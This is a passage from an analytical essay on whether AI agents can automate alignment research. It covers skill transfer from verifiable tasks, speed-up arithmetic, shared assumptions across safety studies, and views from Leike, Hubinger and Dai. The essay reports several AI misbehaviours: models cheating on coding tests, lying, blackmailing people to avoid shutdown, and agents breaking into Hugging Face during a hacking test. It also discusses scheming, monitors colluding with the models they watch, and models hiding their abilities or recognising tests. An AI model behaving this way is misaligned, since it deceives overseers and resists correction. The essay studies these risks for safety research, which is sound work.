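2. The attacker picks the weakest part of the case, such as the assumption that a test on a small model says something about a large one.
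3. The two systems argue about that part, and may narrow the dispute further.
4. A person judges only the last point in dispute, and that verdict decides the debate.

The person doesn't have to study all ten experiments, because one serious flaw is enough to defeat the claim. Developers can use the verdict as a training reward or to check an agent they trained another way.

In this example, though, the last point still requires a hard judgment. Safety assessments also usually require people to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't handle this well when the pieces share assumptions.

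Carlsmith is also unsure how far these methods can go. He doubts that a large team of crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems divided it into small questions and debated each one. But at first, automated alignment research only has to match the best human experts, so the people checking it could be much closer to its level than crowdworkers are to the level of string theorists.

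Another option, which Carlsmith suggests, is to devote skilled people, plenty of time and large teams of AI systems to a few evaluations, then train a model to imitate the verdicts. For instance, a panel might spend a week on each of 100 safety arguments, and the resulting model could assess thousands more. However, the model would also learn any mistakes that the panel shared.

### Whether skill spreads from verifiable tasks

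Models might also become better at judgment without any of this research. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a suggestion they attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly verifiable tasks will improve models at other tasks too. Amodei explained his view to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). The early language model GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a broad sample of the internet, and models began to do things nobody had trained them to do, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Reinforcement learning also began narrowly, with maths competitions, and has since spread to code and many other tasks, so Amodei expects it to generalise in the same way. He says this is already happening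 to a substantial extent.

He is more cautious than he first sounds. He has some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery or writing a novel, and he says models might master everything verifiable but only part of the rest. He also counts subjective rewards, such as those based on human feedback, among the ingredients of progress.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that success on some fuzzy tasks has a simpler explanation. People can judge writing fairly reliably, for example, so developers could have trained models to write well using human feedback or a model's criticism of its own work. Li and colleagues give this some support. They report that models optimised for open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text, and they address this with a reward learned from expert writing. If skill at writing came mainly from training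 on maths and code, a better reward for writing would matter less.

Their other objection is that nobody can grade performance on the target task. Transfer could still be happening, but a developer would have little basis for relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues think developers could get around this problem by understanding generalisation well enough to predict it, or by improving oversight enough to evaluate the task itself. Carlsmith's second stage aims to provide both, so even if Amodei is right, developers may need Carlsmith's plan to find that out.

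Other optimists question whether the unverifiable category is as large as it looks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei and argues that many hard tasks have verifiable parts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the example of models writing code for a research experiment, with each attempt checked against a list of 14 requirements. The models of 2023 were so far from succeeding that the list would barely have separated their attempts, so the task would have seemed unsuitable for training. With later models, the same list distinguished better attempts from worse ones. This is a good warning against treating a task as unverifiable because models are bad at it. But the task already had a usable list of requirements, and nobody has a comparable list for judging whether a safety argument has the right framing.

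Carlsmith also warns that transfer to fuzzy tasks could come too late for safety research to keep up. Developers might train models on crisp metrics until their general ability is high enough for the fuzzy tasks too, but by then the models might be much more powerful and more likely to scheme.

### Experiments on transfer

The best controlled evidence comes from small models. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on different questions and rewards, keeping the training method and the number of questions the same. A program checked the final answers to maths questions, while a reward model trained on human preferences scored whole responses in open-ended chat. The table also includes General-Reasoner, an existing model of the same size trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions.

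| Training | Maths problems solved (MATH500) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths, with a verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, with a verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 30.3% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Some skill did transfer. Training on verifiable questions improved chat performance about half as much as training on chat itself, and nearly three-quarters as much on a second chat benchmark. But General-Reasoner's far larger set of questions brought no further improvement, which counts against the idea that breadth alone will close the gap. The test was fairly narrow, since the questions came mostly from science and engineering, and the models gave single answers and couldn't reason at length first. Chat is also relatively easy for people to judge, so the experiment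 doesn't measure transfer to tasks that are hard to supervise.

In the other direction, a model trained only on chat, without ever seeing a correct answer, did nearly as well at maths as one trained on maths. If this held for research, a good reward for judgment could improve checkable work too.

Agents can also pick up general working habits. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points, after training on 1,700 tasks written by experts. On one benchmark of projects lasting several hours, much longer than anything in its training, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. A comparison of its attempts before and after training suggested that it had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new subject knowledge. Such a habit might have helped the agents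 in the Princeton experiment, which stopped with more than half of their money unspent, but it wouldn't necessarily have helped them recognise which hypothesis deserved more work.

Training gains that transfer to other tasks in one model may not transfer in another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same maths data. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A developer who had confirmed transfer in one model would therefore have to test for it again in the next.

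Researchers have also tried training judgment through measurable substitutes:

- *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used 11,488 pairs of research ideas and trained models to predict which idea in each pair would do better on a given benchmark.
- *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on signs of which papers the research community valued. Its judgment carried over to later papers, to other measures of community approval, and to fields it hadn't trained on.

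The results on scientific taste count against a strict version of premise 4, because a form of judgment learned from a measurable signal carried over to new fields. But the model was still predicting what researchers approve of, which may not be what makes a system safe. The forecasting models learned only which ideas raise a benchmark score, so their forecasts don't show whether raising that score is worthwhile.

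Nobody has a reliable figure for how much skill transfers from verifiable to unverifiable tasks. Pfau informally guessed a factor of 3 to 10, comparing training on olympiad problems with a looser question such as which of two proofs is clearer. If that means looser skills improve 3 to 10 times less, a 10-point gain on olympiad problems would come with a gain of about 1 to 3 points on the looser question. Pfau added that the factor would vary because of diminishing returns.

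### How unscored work limits the speed-up

Even if no skill transfers, automation will make safety research faster overall. Suppose agents do a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole field then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As an illustration, if 70 percent of safety research and 90 percent of capability research were checkable, and agents did checkable work 20 times as fast, both fields would speed up. Safety research would move 1/(0.3 + 0.035), or 3.0, times as fast as before, and capability research 1/(0.1 + 0.045), or 6.9, times as fast. Relative to safety research, capability research would then move 2.3 times as fast as it did before.

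| Assumption | Safety research (70% checkable) | Capability research (90% checkable) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable work 20 times as fast | 3.0 times | 6.9 times |
| Checkable work instantaneous | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Checkable work 20 times as fast and judgment twice as fast | 5.4 times | 10.5 times |

Once checkable work is 20 times as fast, speeding it up further barely helps safety research. Doubling the speed of judgment helps much more, so even modest success in Carlsmith's second stage would be valuable. Capability research would also benefit if the same methods worked there, but safety research would gain proportionally more because judgment takes up a larger share of its remaining time.

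The table's figures depend on researchers moving to the remaining work as their checkable work shrinks. For example, a safety team of ten might finish ten projects a year, with seven people on checkable work and three on work that requires judgment. If agents speed up the checkable work and nobody moves, the team still finishes ten projects a year, while uninterpreted results accumulate. If six of the seven move to judgment work, the team finishes about 29. If those six are only half as productive at it as the original three, the team finishes 20.

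Safety research could also recruit people from elsewhere. To match the 6.9-fold speed-up in capability research, it would need 2.3 times as many equally able researchers. Some of them could be capability researchers whose tasks agents had taken over.

The result depends heavily on these shares, which nobody has measured for either field. If judgment accounted for only 5 percent of safety research, as Leike's account of his own team might suggest, the same agents would speed up safety research by a factor of 10.3, and it would outpace capability research in the example. But counting hours may understate how much judgment limits progress, since a team with free hours may still have to wait for a good idea.

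*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, predicts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capability research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is weak evidence about timing, since it is based on about a week's thinking and a highly uncertain model. The model's formula does show that a tenfold speed-up is demanding, because agents 20 times as fast as people would have to take over about 95 percent of the work.

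### Pipelines that help without transfer

Hobbhahn's case for automating safety work now would hold even if agents never improved at judgment. He distinguishes pipeline automation, in which agents carry out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which agents also come up with the ideas. Hobbhahn expects a pipeline for building safety tests to develop in four steps:

1. Models generate complex test environments instead of short questions.
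2. Developers give the models more human expertise, for example by training them on existing tests.
3. Agents continuously build and improve environments, while people decide which threats to test for.
4. Agents take over the choice of threats too.

The first three steps leave the most important judgment to people, but these steps can still make models safer, because a larger and more realistic set of tests should catch more problems. Hobbhahn sees similar opportunities in automated attacks, in the repetitive parts of interpretability, and in monitoring, where one model checks another for harmful actions. He thinks researchers could make a lot of progress on monitoring with almost no new insights, by trying many prompts, training recipes and combinations of monitors.

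His main reason for starting early is that developers with a finished pipeline can use each new model as soon as it arrives. To use a new model as a monitor, they would first need tests for whether it would collude with the model it watches and whether it hides its abilities. If those tests were ready, they could run them on the first day and put the model to work. Some preparation, such as improving physical security or changing how an organisation behaves, also takes months or years however fast AI becomes. The order of research matters too. For example, researchers should learn to measure and reduce a model's awareness of being tested before they rely on test results.

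Hobbhahn was much more sceptical in 2025 that AI systems could automate research itself. He expected agents to progress from well-defined 30-minute projects to projects lasting months, and their ideas to improve along the way. Agents have since worked for much longer than his early stages required, but the Princeton experiment suggests that their judgment hasn't improved as much.

He recommends that researchers prepare for better agents by writing down many well-defined projects now. This would let them make some decisions before many agents are waiting for them to decide, but they would still have to make the decisions that depend on a project's early results later.

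Commenters on Hobbhahn's post worried that automated pipelines would advance empirical work faster than theory. One argued that if empirical alignment research were automated very successfully without its theoretical foundations, AI systems could start building ever more capable successors before anyone had a framework that would hold for superintelligence. The commenter thought automated interpretability was especially likely to cause this, despite its benefits. A pipeline that only improved monitoring would probably add little to that risk, but it wouldn't supply the missing theory either.

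## Whether safety depends on the tasks that cannot be scored

Premise 5 is that safety depends on the judgment tasks. Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed case for it, starting from what a developer has to know before releasing a model that could do serious harm.

### The argument from the release decision

They describe AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. People and copies of the current agent study the next one. If the evidence is good enough, the next agent goes into use and helps to study its own successor. The argument then has four steps:

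1. Before each release, somebody needs an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. It has to show a low risk, and it has to be calibrated, so that claims rated 99 percent likely turn out true about 99 percent of the time.
2. Nobody can safely measure this probability directly, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models.
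3. Somebody has to decide how much each proxy shows about the agent, then combine the results. Both tasks are hard to supervise, so people and agents alike are likely to make systematic mistakes.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. In alignment, a mistake may come to light only after a dangerous agent is in use.

A developer could therefore be confident and wrong even if every agent was trying to help. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave out both sabotage by scheming agents and research that everyone knows has failed.

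The first step is hard to dispute, especially since Bowkis and colleagues count even informal assessments, such as one person's opinion or a survey of research staff. But it shows only that safety depends on a final judgment, which could be easy. They allow that, at one extreme, a single experiment might settle whether an agent is scheming. Judgment matters more when people must weigh more evidence together.

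Parts of the assessment may also be measurable. One commenter on the paper, who works on verifying physical machines such as robots, pointed out that engineers can measure whether their tests covered the relevant situations and whether the system behaved acceptably in them. On this view, the unmeasurable part is smaller than Bowkis and colleagues suggest, and consists mainly of cases where a system behaves differently because someone is testing it.

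A recent incident bears on the fourth step. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduced the agents' behaviour, reports that standard alignment tests do not measure most of it and that safety researchers had not flagged it as especially concerning. The researchers could reproduce it only because they knew what to look for, and even then it took a lot of work.

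The incident is also an example of the feedback that optimists rely on, because the failure became public, did limited damage and gave researchers something new to test for. The study then develops agents that can elicit a behaviour when given a general description of it, but people still have to supply that description, which is the step that failed in the incident.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

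Human research contains errors too, so the argument needs some reason to expect automation to make matters worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If reviewers always checked the statistics in a paper but seldom the choice of test questions, agents would learn to produce sound statistics about badly chosen questions. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals it is a test. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a person to check, so a model could recognise an agent-written test even if the file name revealed nothing.

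The other reasons concern whole bodies of research. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry and can easily overlook connections between studies. Eventually, aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

The point about shared mistakes has the most support so far. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly converged on one family of methods for each failure. Pfau argued in his comment on Leike's post that science is trustworthy largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A second copy of the same model is a much weaker critic than a separate group. The point about incomprehensible arguments applies only to future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

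They don't measure how undetected errors in human research compare with those in automated research. One of their proposed experiments would be a start. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with an agent's help. This would show which errors escape review, though errors an agent hides on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident.

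Another commenter doubted that the result would be false confidence. People who know that agents' research contains hidden errors will trust it less, so a million papers by agents might change their minds only as much as a few thousand by people. That would waste effort, which is much less dangerous than a misleading safety assessment. But people can discount the evidence correctly only if they know how much the errors overlap, and they can be very wrong about that.

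### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and ten studies each find nothing wrong. A study always gives a clean result if the model is safe, and does so half the time if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, each clean result halves the odds, so ten reduce them to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and that this assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, the studies come out clean whatever the model is like. The probability that a dangerous model gets ten clean results is then

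0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9.2 percent. That is more than ninety times the earlier figure, although no result has changed.

The answer is higher than 5 percent, which is the original 50 percent multiplied by the 10 percent chance that the studies are worthless, because ten clean results are a reason to doubt the assumption. Such results are certain if the assumption is false but only about 50 percent likely if it is true, so they raise the chance that it is false from 10 to 18 percent.

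| Number of clean studies | Probability of danger if independent | Probability of danger with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

More studies of the same kind cannot bring the probability of danger below 1/11, or 9.1 percent. Replacing five of the ten studies with ones that rest on an unrelated but equally doubtful assumption would reduce it to 1.6 percent. A simpler option is to investigate the original assumption. If researchers cut its chance of being false to 1 percent, the probability of danger would fall to 1.1 percent.

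Measurability bias could do the most damage where safety depends on tasks that cannot be scored. Suppose a developer estimates risk from ten studies that share a flaw. Running an eleventh study is a checkable task that agents can do with little effort, but noticing the shared flaw takes judgment. A developer who hasn't noticed it will report too low a risk, such as 0.1 percent.

Real overlaps are also harder to see than the one in the example. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. They add that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. Many can also fail together if the next agent gains an ability they all assumed it lacked, such as manipulating its own training.

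The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. Harm then occurs in one case out of ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one out of ten if they always coincide. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or companies' unwillingness to pay for safety, and tentatively concluded that many techniques would fail in the same conditions. They therefore recommend often prioritizing a technique that fails for unusual reasons, even over a more reliable one. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how large the overlap is.

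Agents may be able to help combine evidence, and designers could score some of that work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents predict correlated events well. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then scoring those studies by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have much less to read. However, if the original research rested on a false assumption, the condensed version could repeat the mistake and still score perfectly.

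### Who vouches for the tests

*Automation collapse*, an earlier post from UK AISI (2024), reaches a similar conclusion without relying on flaws in human judgment. It considers three ways of using AI to develop a safety method. People can design the method and have AI systems fill in the details. An AI system can design it while people judge it by test results alone. Or an AI system can design it while people also read and check its reasoning.

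Judging by test results looks like the best bargain, because agents do the inventing and people only have to look at the scores. According to the post, it saves less work than it seems to. Suppose an agent invents a new training method, and a model trained with it passes every test. There are two ways to become confident that the model is safe:

- Someone can study the method and work out why it produces safe models, which means checking the agent's reasoning after all.
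- Someone can show that an unsafe model would have failed the tests. But then people have in effect designed a safety method of their own, made up of an agent, the environment it works in and a set of tests, and they have to justify it as they would any other.

In the second case, automated research "collapses" into a method that people designed. People still have to write the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Limiting how hard the agent optimises doesn't remove that work, because someone has to explain why the limit is low enough for the scores to remain trustworthy.

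The post concedes that this isn't necessarily bad, since the research could still go much faster, and asks only that people examine such a scheme as closely as they would one without agents. It therefore supports a modest version of premise 5, in which agents do most of the work but safety depends on an argument that people have to make. How hard that argument is to make depends on the failure. It is fairly easy to show that a test would catch a narrow failure, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, but nobody knows how to show that a test would catch scheming.

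Checking agents' reasoning directly is difficult too. The post describes an agent that rewords a harmless prompt until a mostly well-behaved model misbehaves. The result looks like natural misconduct but might almost never occur in practice, and people would need to understand in detail how the agent found the prompt to recognise this. One commenter couldn't see why checking the reasoning escaped the collapse, since people's ability to check it also needs justifying. The objection seems right, and it broadens the post's conclusion. Any arrangement has to start with some human argument, unless people already trust the agents to know when they are right, a case the post leaves out.

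### The case that visible failures are enough

Leike has long thought that developers can manage the problem by finding failures and fixing them. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that alignment had become a problem people could iterate on, and that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it.

By January 2026, when he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, he had more evidence. Early in 2025, he was worried enough about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning to write an internal memo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Anthropic then measured its models with automated audits like those the Petri tool runs. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Models from OpenAI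 and Google improved over roughly the same period. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one kind of failure, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

Leike also argues that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Developers instead need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. He expects such a model to arrive through many small improvements, so safeguards can improve along with it.

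This is good evidence that developers can fix failures they can see. It is weaker evidence about other failures, because an audit is also a proxy, and Leike calls it very imperfect. The improvement might be partly due to models learning to recognise audits. Anthropic looked into this, found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and removed it. The model became less suspicious and less misaligned, and Leike concluded that awareness of testing played only a minor part. The ten-study example needs the same kind of check. The check also took judgment, because somebody had to question the assumption before anyone could test it.

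Agents' success on ten measurable failures similarly supports Leike's view, but Chen and colleagues caution that their evaluations, too, are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in use.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same hope, that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor may be able to do the research needed to align it. Smaller steps probably make each assessment easier, but they also require more assessments, and the risks add up. If each assessment had a 1 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one such error in 20 generations would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A wrongly cleared agent would then help to assess the next one. This calculation leaves out the possibility that people would notice the mistake in time, which Leike is counting on.

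Leike accepts that his evidence is limited, because alignment is still "on easy mode" while people can read what models produce. Once they can't, the work will be more like hill-climbing on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust, a problem he considers unsolved.

### Failures that nobody has met yet

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same evidence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, and that the field could succeed if it only had to train away failures people can easily detect. But he argues that researchers have faced only the easy version of each problem. Misaligned models have so far been easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning and misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. He expects more capable models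 to hide their misalignment better.

Hubinger worries most about training on tasks that take a long time in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards gathering money and influence. A model that developed long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals, and as long as it behaved well, training on results would have nothing to correct. In early 2024, he estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that this would be a catastrophic problem. Nearly two years later, it was still his greatest concern, and he thought developers had hardly encountered it because they had done little training of this kind.

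Hubinger has lowered his estimate of a related risk in response to evidence. He used to put the chance that training on text would by itself produce a dangerously misaligned model at 5 to 10 percent, and he lowered it to between 1 and 5 percent after much larger models showed no sign of it. This suggests that evidence might also reduce the worry about tasks that cannot be scored, even though every success could be dismissed as an easy case.

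Hubinger's view supports premise 5, but not the idea that the core of alignment is philosophical. Most of the research he recommends is experimental. For example, he wants researchers to build models with the kind of flaw that long tasks might produce, and to practise detecting and removing it. They can score this work because they know what flaw they put in. But they can't score the real case, where a developer may have to get the training right the first time without being able to tell whether it worked. He wants agents to end up doing most of the experimental work, but thinks people should study the hard problems themselves in the meantime, partly because otherwise they won't know what to ask the agents or how to judge their answers.

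### Whether the core is philosophical

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, comes closer to saying that the central problems are conceptual. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see that such a problem is unsolved, but they may overlook an illegible problem and go ahead. Dai thinks solving legible problems could therefore do more harm than good, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. He considers making an illegible problem legible almost as valuable as solving it.

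In a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai describes many of the neglected problems as philosophical. His list includes the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on their help with safety research.

Leaders can understand some risks that nobody can measure, so a legible problem is not always scorable. But a benchmark tends to make a problem legible. The problem is hard to ignore when models fail the benchmark, and one reason to delay a release disappears when they pass. If Dai is right, agents that quickly raise alignment scores could make the remaining problems more dangerous, even if every score is accurate.

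There are good objections to this. Dai himself reports Paul Christiano's argument that solving a legible problem, such as aligning current models, can be necessary preparation for solving a less legible one. A commenter questioned whether leaders wait for legible problems to be solved. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok model called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders don't wait, solving a legible problem makes the released system safer without bringing its release forward.

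The same commenter suggested that most of the philosophical problems could wait until after people have built a very capable AI system, provided that the system lets them correct it. Safety would then depend on much less philosophy at first. But the plan works only if the system will accept correction once it is powerful enough to refuse, and its developers would have to judge that from proxies before releasing it.
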